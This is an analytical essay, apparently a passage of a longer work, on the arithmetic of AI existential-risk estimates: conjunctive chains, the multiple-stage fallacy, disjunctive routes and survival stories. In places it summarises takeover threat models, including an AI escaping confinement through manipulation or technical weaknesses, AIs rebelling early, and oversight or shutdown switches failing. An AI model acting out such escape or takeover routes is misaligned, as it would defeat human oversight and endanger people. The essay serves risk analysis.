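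In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, and he gave the same figure in a shorter version of the report in 2023. He later explained that his original numbers implied a lower risk from APS systems than he believed. He had given such systems a 65 per cent chance of becoming possible by 2070, so an overall risk of 5 per cent implied a risk of only about 8 per cent (5 divided by 65) in a world that had them. When he imagined facing machines that surpass people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

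To show how the mistake arises, he imagined a future AI model with an 80 per cent chance of being "scary smart". Suppose a person would put the chance of doom at 50 per cent after seeing that the model was scary smart, and at 10 per cent after seeing that it was not. Their overall estimate now should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42 per cent. But the model is hard to picture because it is still far away, so the person guesses 20 per cent instead of 50 for the first case and gets an overall estimate of 18 per cent.

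This correction assumes that people judge a danger better when they are close to it, which isn't always true. Someone afraid of flying will think a crash much more likely once on board, and Carlsmith accepts that this person should not raise their estimate before the flight. He trusts his future judgment about AI because he will have more information by then. He also concedes that he may have been wrong in 2021.

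### Trump's six stages of doom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, criticised this style of estimate in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* years before Carlsmith used it. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave him at best an even chance at each, and six even chances multiply to 1.6 per cent.

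By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four steps. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the other two (0.5 × 0.5). Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, gave him about 75 per cent. He won the nomination, and Silver wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*).

Trump's win doesn't prove that 2 per cent was a bad estimate, since one in fifty events with that probability should happen. Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015, but says the error was the 25 per cent that Silver's method implied for the last two stages. Comparing that figure with the markets' is slightly unfair to Silver, because traders knew how Trump had won the early contests and by how much. The 25 per cent had to cover every way he could have got that far, including by luck.

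The mistake that Yudkowsky puts first is a failure to update. Whoever estimates a late stage has to imagine a world in which all the earlier stages went Trump's way, and to ask what sort of candidate he must be in that world. Suppose, for illustration, that in August 2015 it was equally likely that Trump was a strong candidate, with an 80 per cent chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 20 per cent chance. Before the race begins, each stage taken alone has a probability of 50 per cent, exactly as in Silver's list. But the chance of passing all six is not 1.6 per cent:

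½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶ = 0.131

That is 13 per cent, about eight times as much. If he passes the first four stages, he is almost certainly the strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 64 per cent, not 25. The figures differ only because passing each stage is evidence that he will pass the next.

One stage can also make the next more likely. By January 2016, according to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, Trump had stayed in the race long enough for the Republican Party's nomination rules to favour him.

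Yudkowsky stresses that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities adjust them too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages is much less convincing than watching him do it. Carlsmith's revision is a good example. He had explicitly made every estimate conditional on the earlier premises, but still decided that he had not imagined those premises vividly enough.

Another source of error is people's reluctance to give very high probabilities. Somebody who never goes above 80 per cent for any step will give a ten-step event at most an 11 per cent chance, even if it is nearly certain. A sceptic who wants a lower answer can always add more steps. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster would have needed something like 90 per cent for winning enough delegates and 80 per cent for then winning the convention. Yudkowsky points out that those numbers would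 have sounded very overconfident without a market to back them. He thinks readers who have studied overconfidence are most at risk of this error, and Arbital adds that those who know about the conjunction fallacy may find a long list of steps especially persuasive.

The calculation also goes wrong if some steps are optional. As with the blight story, the product is then only a minimum for the outcome's probability, because the outcome can also happen without those steps.

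The "Endgame" stage was supposed to be a fight at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that no fight took place. Arbital counts this as an instance of the error. Yudkowsky, writing before the race was over, thought that optional steps had not mattered much to Silver's forecast.

### How far the objections apply to Carlsmith

Carlsmith discussed all three problems in the report. He agreed that his 5 per cent was a minimum, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident. He guessed that such cases would add a percentage point or two. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, replied that catastrophe could come about in many ways, in which case a point or two is far too little.

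To test whether the number of premises was lowering the result, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three. He gave 65 per cent to APS systems becoming possible, 35 per cent to safe systems being much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, and 20 per cent to the dangerous systems then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6 per cent, close to the original. He also reworded each premise to describe things going well, and reached about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

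These checks are weaker than they look, because Carlsmith had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions and admitted that he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would compare the answers of people who had seen only the short version with those of people who had seen only the long one.

Users of LessWrong, a discussion forum where Yudkowsky's ideas have a large following, have argued over the 80 per cent for strong incentives. One offered to bet against anybody who still gave that premise only 90 per cent, because companies were plainly trying to build APS systems already. The other user agreed that people would pay more than $50 billion for such a system, but kept the figure at 90 or 95 per cent because a different kind of AI might be more useful by the time anyone can build one. The two hardly disagreed about the world, but they read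 "strong incentives" differently. That kind of disagreement changes the product of the probabilities, and nobody can detect it from the product alone.

Carlsmith had two further doubts about his estimate that rearranging the premises could not remove. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future generally turn out wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed it with had already chosen to worry about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers but did not claim to have succeeded.

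### The rule is a theorem

Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that nobody should estimate probabilities in this way, which he said he had never done. The product rule is a theorem, and it holds for any number of steps as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. A LessWrong commenter called the belief that the rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". If the answer is too low, either the inputs are too low or somebody has mistaken the probability of one route for the probability of the outcome.

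Estimating an event's probability directly, without splitting it into steps, does not avoid these errors either. Someone who directly estimates the chance that AI takes over the world still has to judge incentives, safety and human resistance, and may forget that all of them have to turn out badly for a takeover to happen. Carlsmith makes this point, and adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

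The sharpest exchange about the method concerned cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. His probability that the freezing company would go out of business, for example, assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had also considered other routes to revival and found them negligible; he put the chance of physically repairing the frozen body, as opposed to scanning the brain, at under 0.1 per cent. He had not been looking for a low answer, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided before calculating how high the probability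 must be for him to sign up.

Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. His first version had many categories of "other" failure, which together gave a 75 per cent chance of something unspecified going wrong, and he later cut them back. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine a string of surprising successes and fully take in what they would mean. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay showed how this could affect the cryonics estimate. On Kaufman's figures, everything up to and including long-term storage had only about a 3 per cent chance of going well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival technology more likely to be developed. To be consistent, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations and adjust most of his roughly thirty probabilities for them.

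Yudkowsky's case rests on two examples, as Kaufman pointed out, and two examples can't show that a method usually fails. Kaufman's counterexample is an online shop that estimates what share of visitors will click, then fill in a form, then pay. He says these estimates are much more accurate than a direct guess at the final share. But a shop can check its estimates by counting how many people complete each step, whereas nobody can count how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster leads to human disempowerment.

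Forecasters of politics and war also lack such counts, but many of them still split questions into steps. A commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters did it all the time. Another forecaster said that people tend to overrate the chance that an alarming sign will lead to a dramatic event, such as a border clash leading to war, and that asking what would have to happen in between lowers the estimate. These accounts are testimony rather than a controlled comparison, and the second forecaster remembered using at most four steps. They suggest that splitting corrects the common error of overestimating but can also make estimates too low.

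In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment published estimates for Carlsmith's six premises from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Their median estimates were higher than his for the first three premises (80, 90 and 58 per cent) and much lower for the last three (25, 5 and 40 per cent). Multiplying the six medians gives 0.2 per cent, but the group's median estimate for all six premises being true was 1 per cent, five times as high.

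People could produce a gap like that by multiplying numbers that are too low. It could also arise without any inconsistency, because the median of several people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 90 and 10 per cent, a second gives 10 and 90, and a third gives 50 and 50. Both medians are 50, so their product is 25 per cent, but the forecasters' own products are 9, 9 and 25 per cent, with a median of 9. The gap in this example runs the other way, so only each forecaster's own figures can show whether the superforecasters were inconsistent. Both of their totals are well below Carlsmith's, mainly because the group thought people would probably contain a misbehaving system before it disempowered everyone.

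*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) offers the most careful argument that the method gives probabilities that are too low in practice. It argues that critics overemphasize optional steps and underemphasize hidden connections between the steps. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. A general belief, such as that technology advances in sudden jumps, could lead someone to think both that safe systems will be hard to build and that dangerous ones will quickly become unstoppable. If that person imagines that safe systems have proved hard to build, they should become more confident that technology advances in jumps, and so in everything else that depends on that belief. People seldom do this, and instead accept the one fact they were told to assume without revising their other beliefs.

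The argument is plausible, but the correlation among reviewers is poor evidence for it. Reviewers who differ in general outlook would give correlated answers even if each had worked out the conditional probabilities perfectly. The author calls the statistical evidence illustrative and reports seeing no good evidence that the method gives low answers in general.

One reader of the essay suggested that somebody making a six-step estimate might have a 90 per cent chance of not setting the first probability too low, then chances of 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 per cent for the later, harder steps. These multiply to 8 per cent, so the reader concluded that the final estimate is almost bound to be too low. But this calculation also multiplies six guessed numbers, and it ignores the possibility that an overestimate at one step offsets an underestimate at another.

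### Twenty-four things that have to go right

Pessimists can commit the fallacy as easily as sceptics, by splitting survival into steps instead of catastrophe. A LessWrong dialogue explores this possibility through two invented characters, the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. Doomimir argues that people can correct an AI system's faults while it is weaker than they are, but that once it is stronger, an uncorrected fault is fatal. He supposes that two dozen things change between these two situations. Even if developers foresee three-quarters of the changes, he says, some of their solutions will fail on the first try, and they will not get another.

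Simplicia answers that the result depends on counting the 24 solutions as separate chances to fail. If each has a 95 per cent chance of working and they are independent, the chance that all 24 work is 29 per cent. For an overall chance of 90 per cent, each would need a 99.6 per cent chance, a level of confidence that sounds absurd. But if the solutions work or fail together, for one underlying reason, the overall chance is 95 per cent.

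She expects them to go together because trained neural networks generalise, meaning that they tend to behave sensibly on inputs they weren't trained on. The training data never fully determine what a network will do on those inputs, but in practice training favours simple patterns, which often carry over. She compares Doomimir's argument with a proof that no program could ever draw pictures people enjoy. Such a program would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right, and if success at each were independent of the others, the chance of getting them all right would be tiny. Yet image generators exist, because the same training improved all of these together.

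Doomimir calls this a stupid question and does not answer it, but other users answered it. One observed that nobody got image generation right the first time. Developers improved their programs over many attempts, and the bad pictures did no harm in the meantime. So the analogy supports Simplicia's claim that the problems are connected, but not her claim that people can solve them without practice. Another user said the developers' record matters, because a team that has noticed problem after problem only once it occurred is less likely to prevent the next one, while a team that has prevented every small problem deserves somewhat more trust with a large one.

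That last suggestion is the most useful, because it replaces an assumption about independence with something people can observe. The multiplication shows only how much the result depends on whether the 24 problems share a cause, which cannot be determined from Doomimir's list of changes. Neither 29 nor 95 per cent is the right answer for AI.

### Typical risk and average risk

All these calculations put a single number on each step. In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Bates argued that this hides how unsure people are of each number. Bates wrote the essay for a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at about 15 per cent if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and had said that an estimate as low as 3 per cent would change its plans. Bates estimated the risk at 1.6 per cent, and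 concluded that we more probably than not live in a world where it is below 3 per cent.

A search of two online forums had found eleven models of AI catastrophe with explicit steps and probabilities, namely Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. So Bates kept Carlsmith's structure, dropped the 2070 deadline, and asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates then turned the spread of the answers into a spread of possible risks, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for another problem.

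A case with two steps shows why this produces low numbers. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if both steps happen, and the evidence leaves it equally likely that the first has a 10 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance. The same is true of the second, and the two are unrelated. There are four possible worlds, all equally likely:

| Chance of first step | Chance of second step | Risk of catastrophe |
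|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The median risk is 9 per cent, and the mean is 25 per cent (1 + 9 + 9 + 81, divided by four). Three of the four worlds are fairly safe, but the very dangerous one pulls up the mean. More steps widen the relative gap. With six steps of this kind, the mean is 1.6 per cent, by coincidence the same as Bates's result, but the median is only 0.07 per cent, and 57 of the 64 possible worlds fall below the mean.

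So Bates is right that when people multiply several independent and very uncertain factors, the typical result lies below the mean, but this doesn't show that the risk is lower than people thought. Imagine 400 planets, 100 in each of the four worlds in the table. Catastrophe strikes 1 of the first hundred, 9 of the second, 9 of the third and 81 of the last, a total of 100 out of 400. An inhabitant who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on therefore faces a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a protective measure is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 15 per cent, they should take it, even though the risk on their own planet is probably 9 per cent or less.

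Bates's headline figure depends on which average is used. A geometric mean, which Tversky and Kahneman used for the Istanbul forecasts, multiplies the values and takes a root, so small values affect it far more than they affect the ordinary mean. In the table the geometric mean is 9 per cent, the same as the median. A commenter on the EA Forum objected to this method with an example in which a fair coin decides which of two biased coins is tossed next. One biased coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. The chance that the second toss gives heads is 50 per cent, but the geometric mean of 99 and 1 per cent is 9.9 per cent. The same method also gives tails a 9.9 per cent chance, so the two chances add up to about 20 per cent instead of 100.

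Converting the probabilities to odds before taking the geometric mean gives the right answer for the coins, but only because that example is symmetrical. For example, if the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 25.5 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 per cent.

Geometric means are also very sensitive to differences between tiny numbers that nobody can estimate well. If two equally likely worlds have risks of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent, the geometric mean is 0.1 per cent. If the safer world's risk is instead 0.1 per cent, the geometric mean rises tenfold, to 1 per cent, while the actual chance of catastrophe stays at about 5 per cent. Bates had to change answers of 0 and 100 per cent to 1 and 99 before converting them to odds, which is harmless for most purposes but shows how much extreme answers affect the result.

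By Bates's account, the respondents' direct estimates of the risk roughly matched the product of their estimates for the steps, and both were somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent. The fall to 1.6 per cent came from the way Bates combined the answers, not from anything the respondents knew about AI. It's also doubtful that the spread of their answers describes a set of possible worlds, because the 42 respondents may have disagreed as a result of reading a question differently. Bates reports that some of them interpreted the word "alignment" differently.

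The result also changes if the steps are connected. If the two steps in the table share a cause, so that both have a 10 per cent chance or both have a 90 per cent chance, only the first and last rows remain, and the mean risk rises from 25 to 41 per cent. The same arithmetic gave the strong-or-weak candidate a much better chance than Silver's. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who worried about one step tended to worry about the others, so a method that treats the steps as unrelated will probably produce too many safe worlds.

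Bates drew a more modest practical conclusion than the headline suggests. Most efforts to reduce the risk that were worth their cost before the essay would still be worth it at 1.6 per cent. That is not a small chance of losing everything, and Bates would think hard before giving bone marrow to a stranger at those odds. But Bates concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether the world is dangerous or safe, and this advice holds even with the ordinary mean.

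In the two-step example, suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and complete protection costs 15. Without further information, it is best to buy protection. But suppose research can reveal whether the first step has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance. If the chance is 10 per cent, the overall risk is 5 per cent, and going without protection is cheaper, with an expected loss of 5. If it is 90 per cent, the overall risk is 45 per cent and protection is well worth buying. The research lowers the average cost from 15 to 10, so it is worth up to 5 units, a third of the price of protection.

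## Arguing that many routes lead to the same end

On the invented numbers, the blight story has a probability of six in ten thousand. Someone who fears a permanent collapse can accept that figure and still worry, because a pandemic, a nuclear war or something nobody has thought of might also cause one. In this disjunctive argument, no single story has to be likely if there are many and any one of them would be enough.

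The AI researcher Kaj Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that AI could lead to catastrophe by many routes. Most discussion had followed a single plot, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes far more intelligent than people, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala's summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), agrees with critics that this plot has many burdensome details, and adds that concentrating on it makes people overlook others. An AI might need only one dangerous ability rather than superiority in everything. Its makers might release it for profit. It might also stay officially confined while giving a company such good advice that no employee dares to go against it.

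Nate Soares, who had criticised Carlsmith's estimate as too low, uses the argument to support a much higher one in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which puts the chance that AI ruins humanity's future within our lifetimes at more than 90 per cent. In reply to people who had said that catastrophe seemed to be a small target, Soares argues that survival is the small target and that most possible futures miss it.

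### Ten routes at 7 per cent

Suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 7 per cent chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 52 per cent. A critic who shows that each route is improbable has therefore not shown that the catastrophe is improbable.

If each route has a 1 per cent chance instead of 7 per cent, the total chance of catastrophe falls from about 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. Few people can tell by reflection which of the two figures is right for an unprecedented event, because both just feel unlikely.

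The reverse multiple-stage fallacy is to overestimate the probability of each route slightly and then combine many routes, which makes the outcome look likely. It comes from reluctance to give very low probabilities, whereas the original fallacy makes an outcome look unlikely by splitting it into steps that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Somebody who never goes below 5 per cent for anything that sounds possible will reach 64 per cent with twenty independent routes. People seldom write this calculation down. More often they say that the case for catastrophe "is disjunctive" and leave listeners to guess the total, so nobody can check the inputs. Experiments on support theory give another reason for caution, because naming more possibilities tends to raise people's estimates even when the list adds no evidence.

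The total also depends on how the routes are related. Ten routes with a 7 per cent chance each can give anything from 7 to 70 per cent:

| Relation between the ten routes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 70% |
| They are independent | 52% |
| All need a cause that has a 10% chance, and each then has a 70% chance | 10% |
| They all happen or none does | 7% |

The third row is probably the most realistic for many lists of disasters. If all the routes depend on the same cause, their combined probability cannot exceed the probability of that cause, however many routes a writer adds.

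Routes can also share a last step. Suppose that ten independent disasters, the blight among them, each have a 7 per cent chance of wrecking industrial civilisation. The chance that at least one of them does is 52 per cent. But the collapse is permanent only if the survivors can't rebuild, and that may depend on a single fact, such as whether a society can industrialise again without easily mined coal. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it can't, the chance of a permanent collapse is 5 per cent of 52 per cent, or 2.6 per cent, and adding more disasters could not raise it above 5 per cent.

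A longer list of routes does not necessarily mean a greater risk. Sotala's summary sorts the possibilities under headings such as how the AI becomes capable, how it becomes free to act and whether there are one or several such systems. Choosing one entry under each heading gives more than 300 combinations, but these are not 300 separate dangers. Sotala lists two ways for an AI to escape, by manipulating people or by exploiting a technical weakness. Splitting the second into five kinds of weakness would lengthen the list without changing the risk. The entries can also overlap. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways in which AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over people and points out that several could happen together, since a system that had gradually acquired power might then find a way to become much more powerful. Adding the four probabilities would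 count such futures more than once.

The routes also don't all lead to the same end. Sotala deliberately includes disasters that kill ten million people or more without ending civilisation. In one example, many half-capable AI systems rebel early because each calculates that a rival will otherwise act first, and they do terrible damage before people contain them. Sotala suggests that such a disaster could weaken institutions and make a later, worse one more likely. The example is a route to extinction only if that later disaster also happens, and that has its own probability.

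Finally, blocking one route can make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of access to advanced AI. Fear of misuse is a reason to restrict it to governments and trusted companies, while fear that a few people will gain too much power is a reason to spread it widely. Suppose each danger has an independent 10 per cent chance, so the chance of at least one is 19 per cent. If restricting access lowers the first to 4 per cent but raises the second to 15, the combined chance falls only to about 18 per cent.

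### The same claim turned round

Two rules of logic, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, connect lists of routes with chains of steps:

not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B)

not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

Saying that there are ten ways for us to die is the same as saying that ten things must go right for us to live. If each of the ten routes has a 7 per cent chance of happening, each of the ten matching safeguards has a 93 per cent chance of holding. Similarly, Carlsmith's chain of six premises is also a list of six ways to avoid the catastrophe he describes, because the argument fails if any one premise is false.

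Anyone can therefore present a forecast in whichever form suits their case, but the form alone does not make the outcome likely or unlikely. A conjunction of ten independent steps, each 99 per cent likely, is about 90 per cent likely. A disjunction of ten routes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, is only about 1 per cent likely. Most real disasters mix the two forms. The EA Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if conditions C1 and C2 are both met, or if C3 is. If C1, C2 and C3 are independent and have probabilities of 30, 20 and 5 per cent, the first route has a probability of 6 per cent and the disaster about 11 per cent.

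Soares's essay shows how easily one form turns into the other. Its title announces a disjunction, but it mainly lists more than a dozen things that must go right. Some concern the world at large. For example, there must be a way to use early AI systems to prevent a catastrophe, and a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out. Others are technical, such as noticing every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The rest concern the organisation that builds the system, whose managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great time pressure. Soares accepts that some of these can substitute for others, so very good technical work might make up for poor coordination between organisations.

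Soares also raises the objection that someone who warns against the multiple-stage fallacy should not commit its mirror image by multiplying the chances of a dozen successes. Soares replies that the successes are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. A civilisation able to solve one of these problems could probably solve others. So listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that Soares is wrong about how competent people will be.

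This is a good answer, but it makes the list nearly irrelevant. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity is competent enough to solve every problem, and that otherwise it has an independent 50 per cent chance of solving each one. With five problems, the chance of survival is 13 per cent. With fifteen it is 10 per cent, and it stays there however many more Soares adds. A reader who thinks the chance of sufficient competence is 40 per cent will get at least 40 per cent from the same list.

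The estimate therefore rests on Soares's evidence about competence. His main example is the American government's response to Covid. Soares says federal agencies banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. That is one government in one emergency, and a reader could choose examples that suggest the opposite. Cappelen and colleagues mention the end of airship travel after the Hindenburg disaster and the effect of reactor accidents on the construction of nuclear power stations. In those cases, people reacted after an accident, but Soares thinks humanity has to solve the problems of AI beforehand. Neither set of examples comes close to supporting a figure as definite as 90 per cent.

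One commenter noticed that every item on the list is a way of failing to make AI safe, while Soares takes for granted that an AI which escapes control will then defeat humanity. If the chance of that is only 30 per cent, the overall chance of defeat can't exceed 30 per cent, even if all the safety work is certain to fail. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares edit the essay, answered that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution never selected people for their ability to do science, and the program AlphaGo Zero needed only about three days of practice against itself to surpass what people had learned about Go in 2,500 years. Bensinger called this a strong hint, not a proof, that machines could surpass people as easily in science. Neither his argument nor a longer list of ways to lose control shows whether superiority in science would be enough to defeat eight billion people.

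### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues deliberately reverse the argument with four survival stories. They look a few thousand years ahead and raise an objection to each story.

- **Science fails to produce extremely powerful AI.** The objection is that money and talent are pouring into the field and that performance has improved predictably with computing power. AI would not even have to surpass people to be dangerous, since millions of systems of roughly human ability might run the economy and control weapons. Some researchers doubt that larger language models will ever be able to plan. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this may affect the next few decades more than the next few millennia.
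- **Humanity bans it.** Governments do not agree that the danger is real, and each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. An accident might frighten them into a ban, but air pollution kills about seven million people a year and nobody has banned its sources.
- **The systems' goals keep them from destroying people.** Companies will build AI workers to serve one group of people in competition with others, and AI systems will need resources that people also need. If an AI proved harmless because it had no interest in humanity and simply left for space, its makers would go back to work and build a more useful one.
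- **People detect and disable the dangerous ones.** Every check depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks build up over time.

These objections, especially the last, depend heavily on the length of the period. A system of oversight with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. A ban that lasted two centuries would also count as a failure over that period unless something else then replaced it. The resulting probabilities are therefore not comparable with a forecast for 2070 or 2100.

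To calculate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each way succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure. They give five examples:

| Outlook | Science stalls | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
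| Mainly hopeful about goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Mainly hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. (Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. The two chances are 99.99 and 34 per cent.) People who differ about four things they can't measure will reach answers this far apart, and the method gives them no way to settle their disagreement.

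Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5 per cent, and that an optimist would need quite strong confidence in particular survival stories to deny it. This is less demanding than it sounds, because under their own formula an optimist can bring the risk below 5 per cent by giving each of the four stories only about a 53 per cent chance. Bringing it below one in a thousand requires about 82 per cent for each, which is harder to defend against the objections.

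Adding more ways to survive also lowers the estimated risk. A fifth way with an even chance of success halves the risk to about 3 per cent, and ten such ways bring it down to 0.1 per cent. Listing ways to survive is as easy as listing ways to die, and the same reluctance to give low probabilities will inflate the probabilities in both lists.

#### Is the list complete?

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, suggests a fifth way. Many superhuman AI systems might exist, some of them hostile to human interests, but none could take over because the others would stop it. Similarly, Dung argues, no person has yet destroyed humanity because individuals lack the power and large groups that want to do it are hard to organise. Cappelen and colleagues had treated such a stalemate as a kind of oversight, though people would not be doing the overseeing.

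Dung argues that an incomplete list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in a way that nobody listed. An incomplete list of destruction stories gives a lower bound. Adding an entry for "any other way to survive" makes the first list logically complete but doesn't help with the estimate, since nobody can judge the probability of possibilities they have not thought of. Dung therefore recommends using both methods. If someone's destruction stories put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but their survival stories put it at 6 per cent or less, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

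This is a useful check on consistency, though the bounds are only as reliable as the guesses that go into them. Underrating every survival story will make the "upper bound" far too high, and overrating them may make it too low. The two methods must also use the same period and definition of catastrophe.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the fifth story and agree that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare themselves to a host who estimates how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away: illness, a better party, a cancelled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, but that would be surprising. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because hosts learn the usual reasons from seeing many guests fail to turn up, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive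 the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that reaching one of the four outcomes would be enough to keep humanity safe. A financial crisis can happen without one all-powerful bank, when a shock brings down many connected banks that have slowly become fragile. In the same way, Vredenburgh argues, the widespread use of fairly limited AI could weaken institutions over time, so humanity might still be in danger after technical progress had stopped. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their first story excludes any AI powerful enough to cause extinction, however slowly. This keeps the model consistent, but it means the first story requires more than a halt in progress, and a reader who forgets this will overestimate its probability.

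#### Are the failures independent?

The formula doesn't assume independence, because each probability is conditional on the earlier failures, but the people who supply the numbers may assume it without noticing. For example, supposing that a worldwide ban has failed should change one's view of the companies and governments that will be responsible for oversight. Cappelen and colleagues first say that the challenges to the four stories are structurally independent, but later note that the challenges to safe goals and to oversight partly overlap.

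Safeguards that always fail together protect no better than one. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) checked seven techniques for making AI safe against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or developers' unwillingness to make the sacrifices that safety requires. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often techniques fail together, but it gives a reason to doubt calculations that assume each new safeguard fails independently of the others.

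Success in one layer can even weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. The example shows that the chance of a ban and the quality of oversight are not independent, since better oversight can make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude from this that people should allow accidents.

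If someone has no idea how likely each of the four ways of surviving is, their estimate of the risk of destruction depends on how they divide the possibilities. Giving each way an even chance puts the risk at 6.25 per cent. Treating the five possible results (four kinds of survival and one of destruction) as equally likely puts it at 20 per cent, and treating survival and destruction as equally likely puts it at 50 per cent. Someone with no view has no reason to prefer any of these divisions. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the relations between the layers make the risk higher for such a person than one might first suppose. Grossi adds that any estimate is also subject to uncertainty about what people's options would lead to and which possibilities exist.

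#### Who has to prove what?

Cappelen and colleagues say that asking for survival stories puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. It's fair to ask those people how they expect things to go well, and many have probably never spelled it out. But by De Morgan's laws this is the same question as before, so rephrasing it can't change how much evidence either side has. Dung takes the more balanced view that neither survival nor destruction is the default, and that each side should be confident only if it has strong arguments.

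Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that Cappelen and colleagues have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, since states also have conflicting aims and do not inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter each other because they are roughly comparable in power, whereas AI would be far more powerful than people. They also say that they meant their objections as reasons to assign a lower probability to the survival story based on AI systems' goals, not as proofs that it is false. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that an optimist who finds the objections weak has no burden of proof to meet.

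### One project and many projects

According to one proposal, the risk from any single AI project is conjunctive, because several things must all go wrong, while the risk from all such projects over time is disjunctive, because any one of them could cause a catastrophe. For one project to do so, the system must have goals that give it a reason to take power, its developers must fail to align those goals with human interests, it must get access to resources in the outside world, and it must be strong enough to succeed. If these conditions have chances of 40, 30, 70 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones are met, the chance of all four is about 5 per cent, so the first project will probably not cause a catastrophe.

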